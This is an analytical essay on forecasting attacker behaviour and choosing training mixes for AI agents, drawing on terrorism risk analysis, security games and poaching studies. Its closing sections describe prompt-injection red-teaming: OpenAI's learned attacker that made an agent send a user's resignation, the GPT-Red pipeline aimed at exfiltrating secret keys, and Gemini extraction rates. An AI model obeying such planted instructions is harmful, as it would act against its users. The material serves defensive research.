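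Several companies' agents also read the same web. Farina and Perdomo cite a result from Narang and colleagues that retraining by *n* developers converges if the square root of the sum of their squared εβ/γ ratios is below 1. If each ratio is 0.5, three developers meet this condition (0.87), but four do not (1.0). The second example can be extended to two equally popular agents, with attackers responding to their average emphasis. If one developer keeps its emphasis at 2, the steepness facing the other falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and its retraining settles. If both retrain on the same measurements, the cycle returns. A developer therefore can't tell from its own training rule whether it will end up in a cycle. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee holds without the condition on the ratios, but only if every developer uses a suitable rule.

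Attackers who invent new kinds of situation are harder to model. In mathematics, the data can be defined as all possible text, so that a new attack falls in a previously unused region, but a developer has only a list of categories with examples of each, and changing their proportions cannot add a missing one. The missing category's share of the training data is zero, so calculating its importance weight would mean dividing by zero. Dalvi and colleagues left the addition of new features in each round to future work, and expected that people would always have to intervene regularly.

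Using a language model to write the missing examples has limited benefits. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated training on generated text made some kinds of text disappear, and others in which fresh or accumulated real data prevented this. A developer that fills its mix with generated attacks should keep adding real ones.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, apply the theory to jailbreaks. They describe attackers as unknown, varied and evolving, and avoid modelling them in advance. Instead, the developer deploys a filter, collects the prompts people write in response, retrains on them and repeats. Zhu and Han prove that this procedure converges if each round brings any two filters closer together, which again requires attackers to react weakly.

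The filter did settle in their simulation, but they had to assume how attackers would react. Every simulated attacker alters prompts by the same formula, in which the benefit of further changes levels off. The printed formula has the wrong sign, so it pushes malicious prompts further onto the malicious side of the filter's boundary, where they are easier to block. The error may not be in the simulation itself, but even a correct simulation would show only that retraining can cope with the reaction the researchers assumed.

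### What a developer can calculate before launch

A developer with no data on attackers can still choose a retraining rule that is hard to destabilise. In the invented examples, setting the emphasis to the latest measured frequency settles only if the steepness at the stable value is below 1. Moving only halfway from the old emphasis to the latest measurement raises that limit to 3, and moving a quarter of the way raises it to 7. In general, moving a fraction *a* of the way each time gives a limit of 2/*a* − 1. The calculation applies close to the stable value and when more emphasis deters attackers. It also shows that the useful measurements after launch are how much the frequency changes when the emphasis does, and how long the change takes.

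None of this gives the frequency itself. Suppose an agent with an emphasis of 2 meets planted instructions in 2 of every 100,000 sessions. The reactions 10/(1 + *f*²) and 6/(1 + *f*) both fit that measurement, but the second has a steepness of only 0.67, which would let even the simplest retraining rule settle. To tell them apart, the developer has to deploy a different emphasis. At an emphasis of 6, the first reaction gives 0.27 encounters per 100,000 sessions and the second gives 0.86.

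When the same adversaries return every season, as poachers do, researchers can collect enough measurements to fit a reaction function and test it in the field. The developer of a new agent has at most one misuse frequency, taken from another product. From that number alone, the developer cannot tell whether attackers will hardly react or will react so strongly that repeated retraining never converges on a stable model.

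## Whether an adversary's choices can be given probabilities

A developer without measurements of attackers' reactions can still ask experts to estimate how likely each kind of attack is. Analysts of terrorism in the United States have argued over whether such estimates are useful. Their problem resembles the developer's, because major attacks are rare, attackers can study the defences, and the defender must spend its budget before an attack.

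### The argument against fixed probabilities

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. It divided an attack into stages and asked experts for the probability of each outcome at each stage, including the terrorists' decisions. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, comes from the study of nuclear reactor accidents.

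The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended against using it. The reviewers found mathematical errors and objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events, like natural disasters. According to the National Academies, the council's parent body, the probabilities assigned to those decisions did not depend on what an attack would achieve.

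The sceptical argument behind this objection runs as follows:

1. An intelligent adversary chooses an attack after seeing the defence.
2. The defence depends on what the defender predicted, so the adversary's choice does too.
3. A probability fixed beforehand therefore describes what the adversary would have done against some other defence.
4. A defender who uses that probability to set the defence makes it wrong.

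The first premise is fairly safe for AI agents, because anyone can open an account and test one. The second is more doubtful. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, support it with an example in which an attacker reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and picks the middle one, expecting the most likely attacks to be well defended and the least likely to work poorly. The attack ranked most likely then has no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might pick whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would come true.

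Both attackers need to know the ranking. Developers don't normally publish their training mixes, so attackers respond to a forecast only through its effects on the agent's behaviour. If two forecasts lead to the same agent, attackers can't respond to them differently.

But keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can either protect heavily against one attack, cutting deaths from that attack to 100,000, or protect lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so it seems that the attacker will choose B and the defender should protect heavily against it.

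But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. The attacker will then choose B with a probability of 60% and otherwise try A. Heavy protection against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Light protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The table extends the calculation to the three possibilities that Brown and Cox consider. It gives the expected number of deaths under each defence.

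| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A / attack B | Heavy defence against B | Light defence against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% / 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% / 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work, with A preferred if both will | 30% / 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that is light protection against both attacks, which never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths. But if the attacker learns nothing, it leads to 60,000 more deaths than protecting B, which is the better choice for a defender with good reason to expect that case.

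### What the two sides disagree about

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic analysis in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows, whether the subject is terrorism or engineering. When Brown and Cox objected, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account and that small invented examples don't show that the critics' own methods would work at full scale.

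In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. This is true, but a defender who doesn't know which row of the table applies can still give each row a probability and average across them. If all three rows are equally likely, heavy protection of B leads to 194,000 expected deaths and light protection of both to 136,000. Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model what an attacker may learn. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone knows enough to choose the rows and their probabilities.

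The sceptical conclusion therefore holds only for a probability that stays the same whatever the defender does. The National Research Council's reviewers wanted the probability of an adversary's choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input", and they considered probability theory adequate for the task. In one model they proposed, the defender invests, the attacker responds to the visible defences, and the defender then reacts to the attack with whatever the investment has provided.

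Even the critics' preferred methods involve predicting the adversary. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and by the harm it would do. In the article's alternative, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence and then picks a defence.

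The formula can fail because its terms are correlated. Suppose an agent has a flaw on half of all days, and attacks succeed 20% of the time on those days and never on others. If attackers can tell when the flaw is present, they might attack on 10% of the days with the flaw and on none of the days without it. The average chance of attack is then 5%, the average chance of success is 10%, and their product is 0.5%. The true rate of successful attacks is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1%.

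Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In an invented set of records from Brown and Cox, attack A succeeded in 46% of attempts and attack B in 11%, so a defender would want to strengthen the defences against A. But skilled attackers used A in nearly all their attempts, while unskilled attackers mostly used B, and both groups did better with B. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and unskilled attackers 5% and 10%. If better defences against A pushed attackers to B, those who switched would succeed roughly twice as often. A developer that compares the success rates of hostile emails and hostile web pages could make the same mistake if different people use them.

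Brown and Cox also claim that experts are slightly worse than random guessing at predicting conflicts, citing Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts. That research concerns political events, so it is weak evidence about attacks that occur every day. Their criticism of a US government system for forecasting international crises is more relevant. A simple model that mostly projected each country's recent past forward came close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. An evaluator of the system pointed out that such a model misses every conflict that is just beginning. This weakness matters for the developer of a new agent, who mainly needs to forecast misuse that is just beginning.

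### Working out a probability from the attacker's position

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines risk analysis with game theory to get attack probabilities that change with the defence. The defender models the attacker's decision, assigns probabilities to what is unknown about it, and calculates how often each attack would be the attacker's best choice. Unlike the spam-filter games, this method doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's costs and gains.

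*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which the adversary either tries a single attack or doesn't. For example, a developer might want to know whether a thief will plant payment instructions for its agent, and whether the agent should ask users to confirm payments.

1. **Write down the thief's decision.** Score a successful theft as 1, a failed attempt as 0 and not trying as *b*. The value of *b* is higher if the thief has other ways to make money. If the thief thinks an attempt will succeed with probability *c*, trying is worth *c* on average, so the thief tries when *b* < *c*.
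2. **Describe the unknowns.** The developer thinks *b* could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. Without confirmation of payments, it thinks *c* could be anything from 0 to 0.1.
3. **Simulate the decision.** A draw of *b* = 0.15 and *c* = 0.07 means no attack, while *b* = 0.03 and *c* = 0.05 means an attack. Over many draws, *b* is below *c* 25% of the time, so the probability of an attack is 25%.
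4. **Repeat for the other defence.** If confirmation would lower the range of *c* to between 0 and 0.04, the probability of an attack falls to 10%.
5. **Choose the defence with the lower expected loss.** Suppose the developer's tests show that attempts succeed 5% of the time without confirmation and 2% with it. A theft does 1,000 units of harm, and confirmation costs 8 units in lost convenience. The expected loss is 0.25 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 12.5 without confirmation and 0.10 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 8 = 10 with it.

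Confirmation is therefore worthwhile. If the developer had kept the probability of an attack at 25% for both defences, it would have calculated a loss of 13 with confirmation and rejected it. The method avoids this error, which is the one the sceptics warn about.

But the method can't supply the ranges in the second step. If *b* could be anything up to 0.4, the probabilities of attack would be 12.5% and 5%, and the losses 6.25 and 9, so confirmation would no longer be worthwhile. The developer has no direct way to find out which range is right, because it can't survey thieves about their other sources of income.

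The calculation is harder if the attacker can't see the defence and has to guess it. The defender then has to model that guess, which may include a guess about the defender's view of the attacker, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) suggests stopping when the defender has no more information to add, and cites experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep. The defender can also allow for different ways the attacker might think, such as by giving equal probabilities to an attacker who follows habit, one who responds to a guess about the defence, and one who plays a game-theoretic equilibrium.

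Banks and colleagues show how to use records of past attacks to forecast the choices of an attacker who follows habit. The defender starts with a small invented count for each kind of attack and adds the observed ones. For example, the defender might start with a count of 1 each for email, web pages and add-ons, then observe eight attacks through email and two through web pages. The forecasts are then 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or 69%, 23% and 8%. Without the starting counts, add-ons would have a probability of zero because nobody has used them yet. The starting counts hardly matter after a thousand observations, but before a launch, when there are no observations, they determine the whole forecast.

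Banks and colleagues report that this approach tends to give more robust defences than a Nash equilibrium because it allows for errors in the defender's beliefs about the attacker. They concede that it takes considerable work and gives poor results if those beliefs are wrong.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Economists faced a similar problem before anyone modelled terrorists. When a forecaster announces a predicted price, people react and the price changes. Adjusting the forecast for their reaction produces a new forecast, which causes another reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani later recalled in *Reflexive Prediction* that this endless regress had led people to believe that correct public forecasts might be impossible in the social sciences.

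In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts both showed that the regress can end. Let *R*(*P*) be the frequency of attacks that follows a forecast of *P*. Suppose that *R* is bounded between 0 and some maximum *M*, and that it is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in attacks.

At a forecast of 0, the outcome can't be below the forecast. At a forecast of *M*, it can't be above it. As the forecast rises from 0 to *M*, the difference between outcome and forecast goes from positive or zero to negative or zero without jumping, so it must equal zero somewhere. At that point the forecast comes true:

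*R*(*P*) = *P*

The earlier example with the reaction 10/(1 + *f*²) meets these conditions, and a forecast of 2 comes true. The theorem therefore shows that adversaries who respond to a forecast don't always make it wrong. It doesn't show how to find a correct forecast, and repeated retraining never reached 2 in that example. The theorem also allows more than one correct forecast. If publicity attracts attackers, forecasts of 2 and 40 might each come true.

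The condition of continuity is also open to question. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel, who thought that real social reactions rarely meet it. Suppose a developer prepares for the number of attacks it forecasts per 100,000 sessions, and a single gang causes 10 if the developer prepares for fewer than 4, and none otherwise. No forecast can then come true. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also found that, in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless it was based on a very narrow class of data.

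Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can cope with sudden jumps by choosing forecasts at random. In the gang example, the developer could forecast 3.99 40% of the time and 4 otherwise. Attacks then average 0.4 × 10 = 4, almost exactly the average forecast. Perdomo's method can learn such forecasts from observed outcomes without knowing the reaction in advance.

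These forecasts are of limited use because they are always about 4, while the real number is always 10 or 0, so a developer can't tell from them which it will be. Perdomo proves that such a forecast can pass every continuous statistical test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The error also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasts with observed outcomes. A doctor who predicts patients' risk of disease may collect thousands of outcomes, but a developer that makes one forecast per launch collects very few.

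### Patrols at an airport and a port

A defender can sometimes rely less on forecasts by acting at random. In a security game, the defender chooses how often to guard each target, and the attacker is assumed to know those frequencies but not where the guards will be on a given day.

Suppose one patrol guards two airport terminals. An attacker gains 3 from attacking the first terminal if it is unguarded, 1 from attacking the second if it is unguarded, and nothing from attacking a guarded terminal. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker can gain 1 by attacking the second. If the patrol splits its time equally, the attacker can gain 1.5 on average by attacking the first. If the patrol spends 75% of its time at the first, the attacker gains 0.75 on average at either terminal, and no other split keeps the attacker's best option that low. To find this split, the defender needs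 to know how much the attacker values each terminal but doesn't have to predict which one the attacker will choose.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on such a game, called ARMOR, in August 2007. It set times for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and assigned dog patrols to terminals. James Pita and colleagues, who developed it, compared its schedules with simpler random ones in simulations, but the simulated attackers behaved as the game assumed, so the results don't show how the schedules would perform against real attackers. The airport's experience can't show this either, because terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that several years without one would be likely under either kind of schedule.

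The US Coast Guard introduced a similar program, PROTECT, for patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011. Eric Shieh and colleagues reported in 2012 that the new schedules removed a pattern in the old patrols, which had been frequent on one day of the week and rare on another. A Coast Guard team playing attackers also judged the new patrols to be a better deterrent than the old ones. That judgment compared expert opinion before and after the change, without a second port as a control. The results are reasonable evidence that the patrols became harder to predict, but not that the model could predict real attackers.

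PROTECT's model doesn't assume that attackers always make the best choice. It uses quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. If option *i* is worth *U*ᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

exp(*λU*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*λU*ⱼ) over all options *j*

*λ* describes how carefully people choose. At *λ* = 0 they pick at random, and as *λ* grows they come closer to always picking the best option. If two targets are worth 3 and 1, attackers choose the better one 73% of the time at *λ* = 0.5 and 88% of the time at *λ* = 1. A later version replaces *U* with a weighted sum of what attackers can notice, such as patrol frequency and reward size, and researchers fit the weights to past choices.

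Quantal response also makes the reaction smooth, because a small change in the defence causes only a few attackers to switch targets. If attackers always chose the best target, they would all switch at once when another became slightly better, and Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem doesn't apply to jumps of that kind. The reaction is also smooth if every attacker chooses perfectly but each has a different *b* and *c*, as in the example of the thief.

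### Poaching forecasts in Uganda and Cambodia

Poachers are better subjects for a test because there are many of them and they come back. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park had recorded snares and other signs of poaching for more than a decade. Using those records, Debarun Kar and colleagues (2017) found that decision trees, which sort places by features such as terrain and past patrols, predicted poaching better than an earlier model of how poachers weigh risks and rewards. A theory of the poachers' motives therefore added little to the records.

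In the same year, Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues published a five-month field test of a related statistical model. Rangers patrolled 27 areas of nine square kilometres each, including five where the model had predicted a high rate of snaring and 22 where it had predicted a low rate.

| Predicted rate | Areas | Distance patrolled | Finds | Finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 130 km | 15 | 11.6 |
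| Low | 22 | 322 km | 4 | 1.2 |

Rangers found about nine times as much snaring per kilometre in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones, but this result depends heavily on one area. The published averages and standard deviations imply that 12 of the 15 finds in high-risk areas came from that area and the other three from a second. Rangers found snaring in two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk ones. If snaring were unrelated to the risk rating, at least two of the five areas with snaring would be high-risk about 22% of the time.

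Lily Xu and colleagues (2020) ran further tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They divided parts of each park into blocks with high, medium and low predicted risk of poaching and didn't tell the rangers which were which. Rangers found more poaching where the model predicted more, and in Srepok they found none in the low-risk blocks, though they patrolled them about as much as the others. Because the results agreed across parks, the first result is much less likely to have been luck.

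These tests show that a model can predict where poachers will set snares when patrols follow roughly their usual pattern. They don't measure how poachers respond to a large change in patrols, which would be more like the release of a new agent. To measure that, researchers would have to increase patrols in randomly chosen areas and watch those and neighbouring areas for months.

### Many small attackers and a few capable ones

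Sceptics about forecasting adversaries may mean that nobody can predict them at all, that one can predict a population but not its individual members, or that prediction first requires data on how adversaries react.

The poaching tests and the monthly forecasts of which software flaws attackers will use both contradict the first claim for large groups of small attackers. For these attackers, the evidence favours the other two claims together. In the example of the thief, the developer can't say whether one person will attack. But if 10,000 people face the same decision independently, individual differences mostly cancel out. About 2,500 people will attack, and the number will rarely be more than 90 away from that.

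Errors about the group don't cancel out. If *b* ranges up to 0.4, only about 1,250 will attack, however many people the developer includes in its model. Only observation can correct such an error, and the successful forecasts of poaching and software attacks all relied on long records. Opportunistic misusers and people who plant instructions in bulk are numerous, like poachers, so developers could probably learn to forecast their behavior. But no field test has yet shown that anyone can do so before data on a new product arrive.

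Nothing comparable exists for a few capable attackers. ARMOR and PROTECT were designed for them, but no attacks occurred that could have tested the models' predictions. The ClawHavoc campaign in OpenClaw's store shows how much can depend on one group's decision. A developer can still assign a probability to such a decision, but even twenty launches would be too few to check the number closely.

Capable attackers may still be predictable in some respects, since their incentives may show the direction of a reaction even when its size is unknown. In the example of the thief, asking users to confirm payments cut the probability of an attack by 60% whether *b* ranged up to 0.2 or 0.4, although the probabilities themselves differed by a factor of two. The developer could be fairly wrong about how tempting the thief's alternatives are and still be right about the percentage reduction, as long as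 it correctly judged how the precaution would change the thief's expectation of success.

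## Setting the training mix when the frequencies will move

A developer must choose a training mix before launch, even if it can't forecast how often its agent will be attacked. It could rely on its best estimate, choose a mix that works acceptably across a range of frequencies, train the agent against an attacker that learns, or launch with a provisional mix and revise it. The developer can combine these approaches, each of which requires some knowledge of adversaries.

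| Approach | What the developer needs to know about adversaries |
|---|---|
| Single estimate | How often each kind of attack will occur after launch, including any reaction to the release |
| Range of frequencies | The kinds of attack, and the lowest and highest plausible frequency of each |
| Training against a learning attacker | What attackers want, what they can see and alter, and what counts as a success |
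| Revision after launch | How to detect attacks, and whether they spread more slowly than the developer can respond |

### Choosing between three mixes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has trained three versions of an agent on different mixes. Obeying a planted instruction does 10,000 units of harm, as in the earlier example, and a needless refusal does 1 unit. There are *f* attacks per 100,000 sessions.

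| Mix | Attacks that succeed | Needless refusals per 100,000 sessions | Total cost per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 500 | 200*f* + 500 |
| B | 0.5% | 1,000 | 50*f* + 1,000 |
| C | 0.3% | 4,000 | 30*f* + 4,000 |

Mix A has the lowest loss if *f* is below about 3.3, Mix C if *f* is above 150, and Mix B anywhere in between, a 45-fold range. A developer that estimates *f* at 2 will choose A. If the true value is 40, its loss will be 8,500 units, compared with 3,000 under B. A developer that estimates *f* at 5 will choose B, which is still the best choice at 40 even though the estimate is too low by a factor of eight.

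If the developer knows only that *f* lies between 2 and 200, it can compare the mixes by their highest cost or by their largest regret. Regret is how much more a mix costs than the best mix at the same frequency.

| Mix | Cost at *f* = 2 | Cost at *f* = 200 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 40,500 | 30,500 |
| B | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 4,060 | 10,000 | 3,160 |

C has the lowest worst-case cost, but its cost is only 1,000 units below B's at the top of the range and is 2,200 units above B's at *f* = 40. B has the smallest maximum regret. The worst-case rule depends entirely on the upper limit, and lowering that limit from 200 to 140 would change the result from C to B. The regret rule is less sensitive here because it yields B until the upper limit passes 308.

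Neither rule uses probabilities. If the developer has some, it can use them to average the costs. In the earlier example of a possible outbreak, *f* averages about 22, and B has the lowest expected cost, at about 2,100 units compared with 4,900 for A and 4,700 for C.

So far, *f* has been the same for all three mixes. If attackers avoid well-defended agents, each mix will have its own *f*, but the developer can still rule out some choices without a reaction function. C's needless refusals alone produce a loss of 4,000 units, so B has a lower total loss than C whenever B receives fewer than 60 attacks, even if C would deter every attacker. B also has a lower total loss than A whenever A would receive more than 3.3 attacks, provided that B doesn't attract more attacks than A.

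The success rates are harder to estimate because they rise as attackers learn. If learning multiplies every success rate by five, costs change as if *f* had been multiplied by five, and B is then cheapest only when *f* is between 0.7 and 30. At *f* = 40, the developer should then choose C. A rough range for the frequency is therefore enough only if the developer has measured success rates against attackers who adapt.

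### Whether weights change what a large network learns

A developer can turn its chosen frequency into an importance weight, but Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that such weights often have little effect. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave errors on one animal up to 256 times as much weight as errors on the other. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but most of the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. Networks with different weights then agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%. The effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

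Weighting training examples matters mainly when reducing errors on one class, such as dogs, means more errors on another, such as cats. A large network can learn to get every training example right, which removes that trade-off.

The usual loss function adds to the problem. Let *m* be the margin by which a network gets an example right. For large *m*, the loss is roughly e^(−*m*), so an example with weight *w* has a loss of

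*w* × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*))

The weight therefore acts like a fixed shift in the margin. A weight of 256 shifts it by about 5.5, and the weight of 0.0004 from the earlier example shifts it by about −7.8. Margins keep growing during training, so a fixed shift matters less and less. If the loss fell more slowly, such as 1/*m*, the weighted loss would be *w*/*m* = 1/(*m*/*w*). The weight would then rescale the margin, an effect that would not fade as the margin grew.

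*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyses how the effect of the weights fades. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fading to losses that shrink exponentially, rather than to the size of the network, and restores the effect with losses that shrink more slowly. Byrd and Lipton restored part of it by penalising large parameters. This remedy is awkward because the effect of a weight then depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with how often attacks occur.

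More recent evidence is mixed. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated Byrd and Lipton's experiments with similar results, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites a finding that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. In fine-tuning experiments on language models, *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that weights hurt performance until the researchers matched the calculation to the training algorithm, and then helped. Reweighting remains one of the most prominent tools for choosing language-model training data, according to *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026).

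Weights probably matter more for agents than for the cat-and-dog networks. Byrd and Lipton trained their networks on the same images up to 1,000 times, while an agent's training may present each situation only a few times and leave many errors. Weights should matter most for ambiguous pages, where the agent must either obey some attacks or interrupt some harmless tasks. If agents did behave like those networks, a twentyfold error in a weight would do little damage, and correcting it would barely help, so the developer would instead have to change how many examples of each kind the agent sees and how varied they are.

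### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the worst-case rule during training. Earlier researchers had proposed it, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to make it succeed with large networks. The developer divides the training data into groups and looks for the model θ that minimises

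max over groups *g* of (average loss of θ on group *g*)

The algorithm gives each group a weight. It raises a group's weight exponentially with the model's loss on that group, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It updates the model in proportion to these weights, so training concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

In one of their tests, networks classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds on land, and a network could classify most of the others correctly from the background alone. The table compares ordinary training, training that samples every group equally often, and group DRO. Each cell gives the average accuracy followed by the accuracy in the worst group.

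| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the bird dataset, that loss more than doubled the average error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%. On the sentence dataset, equal sampling slightly lowered accuracy even on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasised one rare group at the expense of others. The same could happen to an agent if its developer guesses how much to raise the share of rare attacks.

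These gains required unusually strong limits on how closely the networks could fit their training data. Without such limits, group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy in the worst group on hair colour. A network that makes no errors in training has no worst group to improve, which is similar to the reason behind Byrd and Lipton's result. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed an example in which the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a loss of 1.0. For a network, therefore, a fixed training mix that gives the best worst case may not exist.

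Group DRO doesn't require an estimate of how often each group occurs, but it optimizes for the worst case across all possible proportions, including one where every session contains an attack. In the example with three mixes, the loss at 100,000 attacks per 100,000 sessions would be about 3 million units with C and 5 million with B, so group DRO would select C regardless of the evidence about real frequencies. A developer can avoid this by limiting the proportions to a plausible range, but that again requires an upper limit on the share of sessions with attacks. The developer also has to measure losses in units of harm, because otherwise a group of harmless but difficult tasks could receive most of the weight.

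The method also depends on the developer's list of groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that it can still help when the groups are imperfect, but a kind of attack that appears in no group can't gain weight. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for labels by grouping mathematics problems according to how often the model had recently solved them. They used the average loss in each group so that common groups didn't dominate rare ones. The share of problems solved within eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with standard training. Unlike attacks, mathematics problems don't change in response to the model, and the developer still needs examples to sort.

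### Replacing frequency with current weakness

An attacker model that learns can supply examples of attacks that the developer doesn't have. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it uses one to train the agent in Atlas. OpenAI trains a language model by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent. While working on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The model revises the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed.

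One attack was an email that told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI added attacks like this to training because they worked, without estimating how often anyone would send one.

The expected harm from a kind of attack is its frequency multiplied by its success rate and by the harm of a success. A mix based on forecasts relies on the frequency, while OpenAI's priority rule relies on the success rate. Suppose one attack occurs in 40 of every 100,000 sessions and succeeds 1% of the time, and another occurs in 0.1 of every 100,000 and succeeds 50% of the time. The common attack succeeds 0.4 times per 100,000 sessions and the rare one 0.05 times, so a developer that trusted these frequencies would concentrate on the common attack, while a developer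 following OpenAI's rule would concentrate on the rare one.

That is the better choice if attackers move to whatever works. If the rare attack became as common as the other, it would succeed 20 times per 100,000 sessions. Tensor Trust players copied successful attacks far more often than failed ones, so an agent's current weaknesses may help predict what profit-seeking attackers will do next. They predict pranks and protests poorly, because the people behind them may not care whether an agent obeys.

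Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a larger version of this method at OpenAI. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address, and tests drafts on the defender.
3. Automated checks reject the final attack if it changes anything that an outsider couldn't change.
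4. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing the user's task. Training then updates both models.

When trained against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for its recent main models, so most developers can't run the full method.

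Smaller projects have addressed other weaknesses of this kind of training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker beforehand so that the defender doesn't win too easily. *CoER* (2026) trains the defender against past attackers as well as the current one, so the defender is less likely to forget old attacks. Attacks can return, as old spam techniques did after SpamAssassin dropped the rules against them.

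### How much adversarial training has achieved

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The team generated thousands of successful attacks, wrote a safe response to each, and trained the model on the pairs. Attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 had succeeded 92% of the time against that model, but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

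New attacks that the team optimised against Gemini 2.5 did much better. The most effective method extracted a passport number in 53.6% of email tests and 94.6% of calendar tests, down from 99.8% and 100% for Gemini 2.0. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Across three attack methods, the success rate fell by about 47% on average. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks. Attackers could also afford to adapt, since a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10 to develop.

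OpenAI's later results are better. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its trained attacker, also called GPT-Red, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human participants. Against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fewer than 4% of its attempts in the same scenarios succeeded. The paper also reports tests that held back the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, several sets of tasks, and all attacks on coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

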